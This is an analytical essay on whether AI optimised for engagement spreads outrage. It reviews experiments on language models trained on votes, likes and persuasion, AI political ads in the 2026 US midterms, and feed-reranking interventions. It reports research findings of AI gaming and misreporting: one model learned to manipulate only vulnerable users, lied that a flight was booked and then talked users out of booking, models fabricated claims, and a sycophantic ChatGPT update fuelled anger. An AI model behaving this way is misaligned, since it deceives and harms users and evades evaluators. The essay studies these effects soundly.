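The correlation of 0.3 is an assumption and may be too high. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026) examined a social network where all the users are AI models. Accounts that posted toxic material got 0.20 standard deviations more engagement than other accounts, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.1 at most. But 80% of the toxic accounts got slightly more engagement on their non-toxic posts, while the other 20% got far more on their toxic posts. This comparison within accounts is closer to the swimming pool example, where one group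 compares its own posts, and it suggests that selection would favour calmer posts for many accounts.

Publishers already choose headlines by testing which ones get the most clicks. *LOLA* (2024) studied tests of several headlines for the same article. Even the best models couldn't reliably predict which headline would win, so *LOLA* combined the models' predictions with readers' clicks as they came in.

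### Rewriting and selecting without training

Models can also become more toxic while rewriting their own work. In *LCO* (2026), models such as GPT-4 repeatedly revised tweets to make them more engaging, with no retraining between rounds. Toxicity rose in 50% to 80% of the runs. If toxicity changed at random, it would rise in about half of them, so chance could explain the lower figure but is unlikely to explain the higher one. When the researchers added a method for keeping the revisions safe, toxicity stopped rising systematically and engagement improved at least as much as before. The added toxicity was therefore probably a by-product that wasn't needed to make the tweets more engaging.

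A model may not even need an audience's reactions to learn to provoke outrage, because its training data already includes a great deal of text about what gets attention. *Polarization by Default* (2026) asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to choose posts from Bluesky, Reddit and X under six different instructions. The models preferred more polarised posts under every instruction, but favoured negative posts mostly when told to maximise engagement. They also treated toxic posts very differently when told to engage people than when told to inform them. The researchers suggest that some of the models have learned to associate mildly toxic language with engagement.

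### Training models to win votes and likes

In the best-known experiment on this mechanism, El and Zou (2025, *Moloch's Bargain*) trained two small models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches for products, campaign speeches for real American candidates and social media posts about news articles. They instructed the models to stay faithful to the facts provided.

For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote two versions of a message. GPT-4o-mini then simulated 20 audience members, who each chose the version they would buy, vote for or like. El and Zou trained the first model to imitate the version that the majority chose. In a second method, called text feedback, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments on both versions. Choosing from two versions is mild selection, because the better of two is only about 0.56 standard deviations above average.

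Finally, the trained models competed against their untrained versions on new material, and GPT-4o checked what they wrote. The table shows the results for models trained with text feedback, which won more contests on average than those trained with the simpler method.

| Task and model | Wins against untrained version | Populist language, before and after | Disinformation, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
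| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 26.7% → 29.9% | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | – | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | – | 7.8% → 5.5% |

The paper's figure of a 188.6% rise in disinformation for Qwen on social media is correct, but the rise started from a very low rate. Llama became more engaging while its disinformation fell. The abstract also pairs a 4.9% gain in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric, but that gain was Llama's. The version of Qwen that showed both increases gained only 2.4 points.

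Both checks were narrow. "Disinformation" meant any number that wasn't in the source material, true or false. In one example, a post about a bombing in Pakistan gave the death toll as 80 when the figure in the article was at least 78. "Populism" meant charged phrases such as "take back" or "the system is broken". Neither check measured anger, though the populism check came closer. After training, one candidate's speech changed from a vague promise to defend the Constitution to an attack on "the radical progressive left's assault" on it.

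The increase in populism is also a more robust finding than the one on election disinformation. El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Populist language increased for both models and both training methods, by 19% on average relative to the starting rate. Election disinformation didn't change on average.

These simulated audiences may exaggerate the effect. The first group consisted largely of film characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. They had to pick one of two posts, whereas a real reader can scroll past both. They also couldn't look anything up, and El and Zou acknowledge that real people might punish invented facts. The simulations could also understate the effect, since a model playing a voter may respond more politely than a real voter would.

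El and Zou tested real people only on sales pitches. Across 925 choices, 38 people picked the trained Llama's pitch 56% of the time, about the same as in the simulation. El and Zou treated the choices as independent in their statistical test, although each person made about 24, so the result is less certain than it looks. The result also can't show whether real voters would reward populist speeches.

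### Learning whom to manipulate

Averages can hide a system that behaves badly with only a few people. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a version of Llama on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. After each batch of conversations, they trained the model to produce more replies like those rated thumbs-up and fewer like those rated thumbs-down.

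The model had gone through safety training and was almost entirely well behaved at first. Within a few rounds it was encouraging users who wanted to take drugs, steal or commit violence, because the simulated users approved of encouragement. On political questions, it learned to agree strongly with users' views, however extreme. Such agreement could deepen someone's anger even if the model never raised an infuriating subject itself.

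In a further experiment, only 2% of the users in the therapy conversations would reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to give it to those users and to behave properly with almost everyone else. It told the groups apart using background details in the conversation, such as a hint that the user was gullible or depended heavily on the chatbot. The results held even when the background didn't describe these users as gullible. No one told the model to target these users, but treating the two groups differently earned it the most approval.

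By the same logic, a system that learns from engagement could provoke outrage only in users who engage more when angry. Williams and colleagues didn't test that, but their results show why such targeting might go unnoticed. Standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) often showed no change after training, and they showed none when only 2% of users were vulnerable.

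Filtering out bad conversations before each round of training helped in some cases but not others. In one scenario, the model learned to tell users it had booked their flight when the booking had failed. The filter stopped the lie, but the model then learned to talk people out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

The researchers decided in advance what the simulated users would approve of, so the experiment shows what a model could learn from such people but doesn't measure how common they are.

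### Real clicks, ratings and votes

The clearest case with real users is the ChatGPT update of 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model tried to please people by "validating doubts, fueling anger" and "urging impulsive actions", which OpenAI had not intended. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's explanation that the changes weakened its main reward, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". Some testers had thought the model seemed slightly off, but *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that OpenAI launched it anyway because of good results in trials with users.

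This looks a lot like the simulations by Williams and colleagues, on a far larger scale. But OpenAI gave no figure for how often the model fuelled anger, and endorsing a user's existing anger is different from provoking it.

Meta ran a larger experiment, with a real audience, when it trained a model to rewrite advertisers' text (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025, *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*). The researchers used past adverts that differed only in their wording to build a reward model that predicted which wording would get more clicks. They then trained the writing model to produce text that the reward model scored highly.

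They then gave each of 34,849 American advertisers either this model or an earlier one for ten weeks in 2024. The share of views that led to a click was about 3.3% with this model and 3.1% with the earlier one, a relative increase of 6.7%. Training on clicks therefore got real people to click more. The main results don't cover whether the adverts became more alarming. The model was trained only once, on old data, so it never learned from reactions to its own adverts, and advertisers could reject any wording they disliked.

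Organizations smaller than Meta can also build such a system. In *RLNVR*, Krishnan and Evans (2025) made a prototype that uses engagement on Bluesky to learn to write posts. It gives a new post a high reward for resembling a successful past post. They adjusted for how well each user's posts normally do, but point out that high engagement can still come from controversy or manipulation as well as quality. They left a full evaluation for later, so we don't know whether the posts became angrier.

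Some evidence suggests otherwise. In *KARMA*, Scott and Roberts (2026) trained a reward model on about 360,000 Reddit comments to predict which would score well in users' votes, then used it to train six small, mostly old models. When this training used ordinary chats, toxicity fell in five of the six models. When it used Reddit conversations, toxicity rose in three and fell in three.

One likely reason is that Reddit users can downvote comments, so an infuriating comment may lose points there, while many feeds rank a post higher when it gets angry replies. Truthfulness did worse than politeness, falling in all six models after training on ordinary chats. Training on real users' approval may therefore teach a model to be pleasant but less truthful.

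None of these studies combined real engagement, repeated rounds and a measure of outrage, so the size of the effect outside simulations is unknown.

### Why the choice of reward matters

The swimming pool calculation works for any reward, but if outrage is negatively correlated with the reward, selection reduces outrage. In some of the earlier experiments, emotional wording made people believe false claims less. If outrage had a correlation of −0.1 with belief, the most convincing of 12 versions would be, on average, about 0.16 standard deviations calmer than a typical version. Two groups could therefore start with the same 12 posts and choose ones with opposite tones if one group selected for clicks and the other for belief.

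Rewarding an AI system for changing what people believe can also be dangerous. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained small models to act as prosecutors in historical cases from the Old Bailey, London's criminal court. The models were rewarded almost entirely for how far they moved a simulated juror towards a guilty verdict. One model moved a sceptical juror, who started out thinking there was a 10% chance of guilt, by 37 percentage points before training and 86 after.

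The number of claims the model invented rose from about one per case to more than six, despite instructions to be honest. Logical arguments were also associated with larger changes in belief, so the reward favoured both good and bad methods. The researchers classed appeals to fear, anger and guilt as acceptable, so the increase they report in misaligned tactics does not show whether the model appealed to outrage more often.

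The juror was another model and couldn't consult the evidence, so making up facts carried little risk. In the British experiments on human opinion, a reward model for persuasion lowered accuracy only slightly. A system rewarded for opinion change measured weeks later might learn to rely on facts, since people would have had time to discover its false claims. None of these studies trained a system that way.

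Changing the reward also worked better than giving instructions. When Wei and colleagues listed the forbidden tactics in the instructions, the model still used them, even though its written reasoning reflected the rules. Penalizing each forbidden tactic in the reward cut the use of these tactics by more than half, but it also made the gain in persuasion much smaller.

A campaign wants votes, but votes are too rare to use as a training reward. Meta's researchers faced a similar problem. The company's advertisers mostly want sales, but sales are so infrequent that the researchers trained on clicks instead. A campaign would have the same reason to train on clicks, even though engagement and votes can conflict, as they did with the stickers in the Philippine election experiment.

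## How much AI-made outrage and fear is being spread, and what effect has it had?

AI-made material that seems designed to anger or frighten people has reached millions, but nobody has measured how much of it there is. There is even less evidence about its effect on people's beliefs or votes. By one count, political groups spent $187 million promoting AI-generated adverts before the American midterm elections of November 2026. About nine-tenths of those adverts came from the Republican side, which lost heavily. The adverts may still have won some votes, since an election result is a poor measure of the effect of one kind of advert.

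### What the counts measure

Volume is the amount of material people publish, reach is how many people see it, and effect is the change in what those people share, believe, think or do. Ten thousand AI videos with 20 views each have fewer total views than one video with 300,000. Views are a rough measure of reach, because one person can watch many videos and a view may last only a few seconds.

Most of the figures for 2026 measure volume or reach, which journalists and researchers can get by counting posts and reading the view counts under them. To measure an effect, they would need to know what the same viewers would have thought if they had not seen the posts.

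### Videos that earn money from views

Tani (2026), in *Paid actors, AI writing*, reported for the news site Semafor on "ghost creators", a new kind of political video business that combines paid actors with AI writing. Their nearly identical, sensationalized videos attacking Democrats were reaching millions of viewers. YouTube acted against the accounts in the story within days, according to Tani and Massara (2026) in *YouTube cracks down on ‘ghost creators’*.

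These businesses paid actors even though AI can generate a presenter. Real actors may be worth the money, since people in the experiments on climate disasters lost sympathy for a cause when they suspected its pictures were artificial. A search for AI-generated videos could easily miss the ghost creators, because viewers see a real person.

Stan describes YouTube channels that invent stories of collapse in Democratic-run states. The stories follow a formula, claiming that big companies are fleeing California, shops are running out of food, and teachers are quitting in large numbers. One channel falsely claimed that Walmart was closing hundreds of stores in the state. Some of the videos got hundreds of thousands of views.

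YouTube shares advertising revenue with channels that qualify. These channels earn money from viewers who believe in the food shortage and from those who watch to mock it. An owner can profit without caring how Californians vote. If videos about empty shelves get more views than videos about road repairs, an owner who follows the viewing figures will end up publishing many videos about empty shelves, much like the campaign group that chose among 12 posts about a swimming pool.

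People can do the same work cheaply without AI. *An Army of Paid Creators Is Carpeting the Web With Political Content* (Bensinger and Thompson, New York Times, 2026) identified more than 100 people whom a progressive group had paid up to $30 a post for videos about affordability. One of them, "Drew", posed as a young man struggling with grocery bills near Dallas, and later admitted that he didn't live in Texas. His video comparing the cost of living in Texas and California got nearly 3 million views, which at $30 works out to about one cent per thousand views.

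Most posts surely do far worse than Drew's. If a person will make a video for $30, AI can't save a campaign much on each one, but it could let the campaign make many more videos and so have more chances of a hit.

### Antisemitic posts

CyberWell's *AI-Generated Antisemitism*, a report by an organisation that monitors antisemitism online, covers 307 AI-generated posts from January 2025 to February 2026. Together they had over 30 million views and more than 2.8 million interactions. The posts averaged about 98,000 views each, though a few very popular ones probably account for much of the total. Instagram had a quarter of the posts but 65% of the engagement.

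CyberWell's report gives good evidence that AI-generated antisemitism can reach a large audience. It can't show how common such posts are, because CyberWell's staff searched for and vetted posts rather than taking a random sample. Over 98% of the posts date from June 2025 or later, which CyberWell sees as a sharp increase. Changes in how its staff searched could explain some of that increase.

This material appeals to more than anger and fear. About a fifth of the posts (21.2%) contained violent rhetoric in response to events. More (33.2%) depicted Jews as greedy or obsessed with money, and another 21.5% contained hate speech about the Holocaust, often as mockery. The last two kinds of post invite contempt or laughter at least as much as outrage. A joke that amuses some viewers may also frighten Jewish viewers.

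Platforms eventually removed nearly two-thirds of the posts, but posts that glorified or incited violence often got hundreds of thousands or millions of views first. The view counts don't separate people who agreed with a post from people who found it disgusting.

### An influence operation that sounded like ordinary news

In October 2026, OpenAI reported that it had stopped Iranian operatives who were trying to place almost 100 fabricated news stories in small and medium-sized outlets around the world. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes how the operatives used ChatGPT to write copy and invent seven reporters. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, said the articles "looked and felt and read authentic", so legitimate outlets published them.

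The counts of 100 stories and seven reporters both measure volume. A published story fooled an editor, but a small outlet may have few readers, and those readers may not have believed the story.

The operation relied on sounding like ordinary journalism, which made sense because emotional wording usually makes false claims less believable. A calmly worded report of an invented atrocity could still infuriate people who believed it.

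A company's threat reports cover only the misuse it detects on its own products. OpenAI's reports, for example, omit operatives who run a downloaded model on their own computers and those who use ChatGPT without getting caught. The reports therefore give only a minimum for the number of operations. They may also make operations look less effective than they are, because an operation caught early has had little time to find an audience.

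### AI adverts in the 2026 midterms

Political adverts are the best-documented category because commercial trackers record what campaigns show and estimate what they paid. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that studies election advertising, published three counts of AI adverts in 2026. The first appeared in *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* in May, and the second in *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). Greenwood (2026) reports the third in *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*.

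| Count | AI adverts | Spending | From Republican or conservative sponsors | With an AI disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | 33 | about $20 million | 70% | 48% |
| Early September | 164 | just under $80 million | 80% | 31% |
| Mid-October | 220 | over $137 million | 81% | 27% |

The percentages are shares of adverts, not of spending. The project had found less than $50,000 of spending on such adverts in the entire 2024 election cycle.

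After the election, Deck (2026) cited a higher total from the journalism organisation Poynter in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*. That total was more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure, and 90% of the adverts came from Republican-affiliated groups.

Spending did grow, but the "3,000 times" figure mostly reflects how little campaigns spent on AI adverts in 2024. AI adverts were also a small part of political advertising, at least early on. The $20 million in the May count was roughly 1% of the nearly $2 billion campaigns had spent by then.

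All these totals are probably too low. The Wesleyan researchers found adverts by following news reports, searching for disclaimers and looking for AI visuals themselves, so they will have missed adverts that used AI less obviously. Greenwood cites a survey in which 83% of political professionals used AI at work at least once a week, up from 59% a year earlier. Their uses include drafting scripts and fundraising emails, and a count of adverts would miss any alarming emails that AI wrote.

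The share of adverts with a disclaimer fell from about half to about 27%, as labelled adverts rose from about 16 to 59 and unlabelled ones from about 17 to 161. Campaigns may have become less willing to disclose their use of AI, or the researchers may have become better at spotting unlabelled adverts. Either way, the true share with a label is probably below 27%, because a search for disclaimers finds labelled adverts more easily than unlabelled ones.

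In September, advertisers also spent about 60% more per unlabelled advert than per labelled one. Unlabelled adverts made up 69% of the adverts and 78% of the spending. Thirty states require some form of disclaimer, but there is no federal requirement.

### How many of the adverts used anger or fear?

The published totals cover all adverts that used AI, whatever emotion they appealed to, so the $187 million can't be treated as spending on outrage.

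Some adverts were plainly meant to provoke. PolitiFact describes a series by the group Citizens for Sanity about James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas. One advert shows an invented scene in which a lifelike Talarico announces that Jesus was "a radical feminist" while a woman hurries three children past and warns them not to make eye contact. *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (Solender, 2026) lists defaced Bibles and a board game with a "Death to America" card among the images in that autumn's attack adverts.

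AI also makes it easier to suggest guilt by association. Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026) quotes the New York Times on Republican adverts that showed opponents alongside polarizing Democrats such as Hillary Clinton and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. An advert that shows a fabricated meeting can anger viewers even if its script contains no false statements.

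On Noggle's account of manipulation, an invented scene is clearly manipulative if it makes viewers angry about something that didn't happen. An advert that dramatizes a position the candidate really holds is a less clear case, because viewers might be just as angry if they knew the facts.

### What the election result can show

After the election, NPR published *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026). Republicans had suffered what the article calls bruising losses up and down the ballot, and their strategists said campaigns were still learning how to use AI in adverts. Talarico, one of the candidates deepfakes targeted most, won his race.

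If AI attack adverts were powerful enough to overcome everything else in a campaign, the party that ran most of them should have done better. But the result doesn't support the headline that they "didn't sway voters". A candidate who would have won by 4 points without the adverts might win by 3 with them, so adverts can sway voters without changing who wins. Campaigns also aim attack adverts at strong opponents in close races, so the targets will often do well even if every advert loses them votes.

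Talarico also made the AI adverts an issue in his own campaign, so any effect on the result combines the attacks with his reply to them. *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical. Dems bet it will backfire* (Shuham, 2026) describes an advert in which he walked through a warehouse full of televisions playing the attacks on him. He said he didn't need AI because the facts about his Republican opponent, Ken Paxton, were damaging enough. Another of his adverts was labelled "Made by humans, not AI".

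Some evidence suggests that AI campaign adverts could provoke a backlash. Greenwood reports a survey in which 95% of likely voters called it unacceptable for a campaign to make an AI video of an opponent saying something they never said. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* refers to growing evidence that such adverts might hurt the candidate they are meant to help. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, suggested in Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) that Paxton would probably have done better to present Talarico's quotes on their own.

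AI-made adverts can still affect voters who disapprove of them. Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, told Axios that an advert's emotional impact can persist even when voters know the advert is synthetic. This matches the deepfake experiment in which viewers thought worse of a politician after watching a video they didn't find credible. An advert could lower a voter's opinion of both its target and its sponsor.

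AI videos can also bring a candidate attention without necessarily winning votes. According to FiftyPlusOne, Spencer Pratt, a candidate in California, became prominent partly because of widely shared AI videos, many with scenes inspired by comic books. Fans made many of the videos, and Pratt shared them. That attention could help a little-known candidate a good deal, even if most viewers were only amused.

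### The cost of changing a mind

Zhongren Chen and colleagues at Yale and elsewhere estimated the cost of persuading voters with a chatbot. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) describes their two experiments. In the first, 5,150 people watched an unrelated video, watched a three-minute video of a teacher arguing for a pro-immigration policy, or talked to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which argued for the same policy. The chatbot posed as a human with some participants and identified itself as AI with others.

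The chatbot and the teacher were about equally persuasive, both immediately afterwards and five weeks later. It made no difference whether people knew they were talking to AI. A second experiment covered college tuition for illegal immigrants, transgender people's access to toilets, and the minimum wage. In that experiment, the human video was about as persuasive as the chatbot or slightly more so.

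Using these results in simulations, the researchers estimated that a chatbot would cost $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods. They also concluded that traditional methods currently work better at large scale, because it is hard to get many people to talk to a political chatbot.

Cheaper AI can do little to lower the cost of persuading a voter when most of the money goes to advertising. Suppose a campaign spends $5 on advertising for each person who starts a conversation with an AI, each conversation costs 5 cents to run, and one person in ten changes their mind. Each persuaded voter then costs $50.50. If the AI were free, that would fall only to $50. If advertising cost half as much instead, it would fall to $25.50.

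Now suppose the state has 10 million voters, but only one in 200 will ever talk politics with a campaign's chatbot. However much the campaign spends, it can have only 50,000 conversations and persuade 5,000 people. Television adverts costing $100 per voter persuaded could win over 50,000 people for $5 million, if they reached enough voters, so a campaign that needs 50,000 votes will choose television.

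In the field experiment with a hidden persuader, eight weeks of ordinary chatbot use barely changed opinions, which suggests the same limit. Models have become more persuasive since Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which should lower the cost per voter, but better arguments can't persuade people who never start a conversation with the chatbot.

Outrage may matter most to a campaign as a way to get people's attention. If an infuriating video halves the cost of getting that attention, the campaign could find it worth making even if it persuades nobody, though the video might mainly attract people who already agree with it.

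### Are the fears overblown?

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and other sceptics argue that demand limits the spread of misinformation more than supply does. Someone who wants to hear that California is collapsing could already find more such stories than she had time to read, so AI-made stories mostly compete with the older ones for her time. On this view, a tenfold increase in volume might hardly increase the time people spend on false stories.

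Sceptics also point out that exposure is concentrated in a small group. This is consistent with the Austrian Twitter data, in which few users ever shared an untrustworthy link. People who seek out such material tend to already hold the views it supports, so it may not change their views much.

Skeptics' best evidence is that many predictions about AI in elections failed. Before the 2024 American election, voters in New Hampshire received phone calls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the primary. *'Not the AI election'* (Tuquero, 2024) recounts that the Federal Communications Commission banned AI voices in such calls within days, and that 16 states passed laws on AI in elections. A review by the Social Science Research Council concludes that many of the predicted threats did not appear in large volumes, and that AI did not affect the outcomes of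 American elections. VICE reports that the Alan Turing Institute, a British research body, found almost no evidence of an effect on the European elections it studied.

These findings are strong evidence against a dramatic effect in 2024. They are less useful for predicting later elections, because campaigns had hardly started using the technology. An election with under $50,000 of known AI advertising can't show what $187 million would do. The 2026 result partly fills that gap and supports the sceptics, but who won is weak evidence of whether the adverts worked.

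The data from 2024 were also limited. Brookings compared its own database of election-related AI content with several others and found that four of them had fewer than 100 examples each. A Purdue University database, which included posts by ordinary users, had just under 500 going back to 2017. None came close to representing everything people had posted. Because researchers could find so little of the material, their failure to find an effect is only weak evidence that there was none.

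Small effects are hard to detect even in a good experiment. Suppose AI adverts move one voter in a hundred to the other side, enough to decide any two-candidate race with a margin below 2 points. A researcher who assigns the adverts at random would need about 39,000 people who see them and another 39,000 who don't to have an 80% chance of detecting that shift. Few persuasion studies are anywhere near that size. However, an effect this hard to detect can't be the overwhelming one that many people predicted.

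Concentrated exposure is more reassuring about elections than about violence, because an election depends on large numbers of people, while one person can commit an attack. A violent antisemitic video could be dangerous even if it encourages only a few viewers, and a survey of average opinion would miss them.

AI fakes could also do harm even if no one believes them. Nathaniel Persily told Axios that the bigger worry is that bad actors will dismiss real recordings as deepfakes. Ernesto Calvo, a political scientist at the University of Maryland, predicted in The Texas Tribune (2026) that, in the long term, AI videos will make voters care less about whether information is accurate. After the 2024 elections, in which AI was used to recreate the late dictator Suharto in Indonesia, a person interviewed by NPR (2024) thought the general pollution of information had led people to "give up".

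These are predictions and impressions, and nobody has yet measured the change they describe. Measuring it would be harder than measuring the effect of an advert. A researcher can keep one group of voters from seeing a particular advert, but if years of AI videos make everyone a little more cynical, there is no unaffected group to compare them with.

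## What can platforms do?

Moving hostile political posts down the feed can reduce the anger people feel while scrolling. In experiments, this also made people feel slightly warmer towards the other party and slightly reduced engagement. Reminders, corrections and several other measures target false claims, so they do little about posts that use accurate facts to make people angry. European regulators have begun to challenge feeds that rank posts by engagement, but their main case concerns videos about sadness and body image rather than political outrage.

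### Moving hostile posts down the feed

A platform can change what people see by reordering posts, without deleting any. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, tested this on X during the 2024 American presidential campaign. They didn't need X's cooperation because 1,256 Democrats and Republicans agreed to install a browser extension that reordered their feeds.

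A large language model scored each political post for eight signs of hostility towards the other party or towards democracy. The signs included dislike of the other party, support for political violence, opposition to bipartisan cooperation and a biased reading of political facts. A post with at least four signs counted as hostile.

An earlier version of the paper, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), describes two parallel experiments. Everyone used an ordinary feed for three days. For the next week, some of the 727 people in one experiment got a feed with hostile posts moved far down, and some of the 529 people in the other got extra hostile posts that agreed with their politics. The rest kept their ordinary feeds.

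People who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group, on a scale from 0 to 100. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.15 to 4.06, so the true effect could be close to zero or nearly twice the estimate. People who saw more hostile posts ended up 2.48 degrees colder than their own control group.

In short surveys inside the feed, people who saw fewer hostile posts reported anger 5.05 points lower out of 100, and those who saw more reported anger 5.13 points higher. Sadness changed in the same directions. In the survey after the experiment, emotions no longer differed significantly between the groups, so the effect on anger was probably short-lived.

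These effects came from a fairly small change. Hostile posts made up about a tenth of what participants saw, and the extension kept about nine-tenths of them out of view. Someone who saw the average of 158 posts a day would therefore see roughly 15 fewer hostile ones.

The two versions of the paper differ on whether showing people fewer hostile posts affected their use of X. The earlier version reports no significant change in reposts, likes or time spent on X. In the published version, according to ScienceBlog's *Algorithms Can Pull Us Apart*, people shown fewer hostile posts spent somewhat less time on X and saw and liked fewer posts, but engaged with the posts they saw at a slightly higher rate.

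This method doesn't depend on whether a post is true or who made it, so it would demote an accurate, AI-written attack on the other party. But the model scored only the text of each post, so an AI video of a candidate defacing a Bible could avoid demotion if its caption was bland. The method also covered only party politics, so a frightening story about an old robbery would not have been demoted.

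### Ranking by approval across divides

Demoting hostile posts requires someone to define hostility. Bridging-based ranking avoids some of this problem by favouring posts that people on opposing sides approve of. X already uses the idea for Community Notes, the corrections that users write under posts. As Li and Bakker (2026) explain in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, a note needs "helpful" ratings from people who have disagreed in the past, not just from a majority.

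In simplified form, the system assumes that

rating = *q* + *l* × *s*,

where *q* is the note's helpfulness score, *l* is the rater's leaning (−1 for left, 1 for right) and *s* is the note's slant. It estimates all three from patterns in the ratings, without asking anyone about their politics.

Suppose that 90 people on the left and 10 on the right rate two notes:

| | Left says helpful | Right says helpful | Simple vote | Helpfulness score *q* |
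|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 81 of 90 | 2 of 10 | 83% | 0.55 |
| Note B | 63 of 90 | 7 of 10 | 70% | 0.70 |

For note A, the left's ratings average 0.9 and the right's average 0.2, so *q* − *s* = 0.9 and *q* + *s* = 0.2, which gives *q* = 0.55 and *s* = −0.35. Note A wins the vote only because most raters lean left, while note B has no slant and scores higher on helpfulness. The real system also adjusts for how generous each rater is and lowers the scores of notes with few ratings.

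The largest test of similar ideas on whole feeds is *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026). For six months around the 2024 election, a browser extension changed what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, X and Reddit. The researchers randomly assigned each person to the platforms' own ranking or to one of five alternatives:

- moving up posts that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning;
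- doing the same, but also moving down posts with insults, attacks on groups or moral outrage;
- replacing political posts with ones that a language model predicted would appeal to both average Republicans and average Democrats;
- replacing political posts with ones that broke party stereotypes;
- adding news from 95 credible outlets with varied politics.

Across all five, a combined measure of hostility between parties fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other shrank by about 1.5 degrees out of 100. Stray and colleagues call this similar to the earlier result on X, but part of it came from people cooling towards their own party, so warmth towards the other side rose by less than 1.5 degrees.

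A ranking that moved outraged and insulting posts down and constructive posts up reduced hostility by 0.042 standard deviations, while one that only moved constructive posts up had no statistically significant effect. This suggests that demoting outrage helps more than promoting constructive posts, but the two results were too close for the researchers to be sure that they differed.

Adding news worked about as well, at 0.044, so a platform may not have to demote anything. The third ranking, the closest to bridging in the strict sense, had no significant effect on its own.

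On average, the five rankings changed use of the platforms only slightly, cutting it by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, and increasing it by 0.32 minutes on X. If the figure for X is right, X's own ranking wasn't the best one for keeping people on X. People reported slightly worse experiences overall, mainly because of the added news and the posts that broke stereotypes. The ranking that demoted outrage had no significant effect on people's experiences.

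The researchers found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy with the other side or support for political violence. Three of their ten main outcomes changed significantly. The experiment ran only on desktop computers, although most people use social media on their phones. Of the participants, 62% were Democrats or leaned Democratic.

Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform changed everyone's feed, because politicians and other creators would then have a reason to write more constructively. But these creators might also learn to fool the ranking. For example, a campaign that can generate 12 versions of an attack can pick the one that scores highest for compassion, even though the people it targets may not find that version any kinder.

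### Is it fair to demote anger?

The main objection to demoting outrage is that some outrage is deserved. Suppose a user writes that a minister took bribes, that the minister's party covered it up, and that nobody should work with that party until it apologises. The post expresses dislike, distrust and opposition to cooperation, so with one more sign of hostility it could meet the threshold in the experiment on X. The anger may be proportionate if the accusations are true, but the model scored hostility without checking them.

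Piccardi and colleagues found no detectable difference between Democrats and Republicans in how they responded to the new feed. But a ranking can affect both parties' supporters equally and still demote more posts from one side. To show whether it does, a platform would have to publish the number of posts it demoted from each side. Even unequal numbers wouldn't prove bias if one side wrote more hostile posts.

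Demotion is milder than removal because users who keep scrolling can still find the post. Stray and colleagues also say they want to make conflict constructive, not eliminate it. But someone who posts about a real injustice may care a great deal whether people see it on the first screen or the tenth.

The objection also partly applies to bridging. Bridging protects complaints that both large parties share, such as anger at an unsafe railway, but a small minority with a grievance that both parties ignore would struggle to get approval from either.

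The objection is much weaker when users choose the ranking. A browser extension or a platform setting could let people demote hostile posts without the platform deciding for everyone which anger is legitimate. But the people most drawn to outrage might be the least likely to turn it on. The experiments can't show who would, because they assigned rankings at random.

### Reminding and training readers

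A platform can also try to change how people judge their feed without changing the feed itself. An accuracy prompt reminds people to consider whether something is true, for instance by asking them to rate the accuracy of one unrelated headline. In *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach for reducing the spread of misinformation*, Pennycook and Rand (2022) combined 20 experiments involving 26,863 people and found that the prompts lowered people's intention to share false headlines by about 10% relative to the control group.

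The effect was smaller on a real platform. *Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads* (Lin, Garro and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with about 33 million Facebook users. Among those who had shared misinformation the previous week, seeing an accuracy prompt reduced the chance of sharing any in the next hour by 2.6%. The reduction is small, but a prompt costs very little and a platform can show it to everyone.

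McLoughlin and colleagues doubt that prompts will help much with outrage, because they think people share outrageous posts for reasons unrelated to accuracy, but their evidence was fairly weak. A direct test would show people prompts before both outrageous and calm headlines and compare the effects. Even a successful prompt would do nothing about accurate material. A Gallup resident who checked the robbery story would have found that the robbery happened, but might not have thought to check the date.

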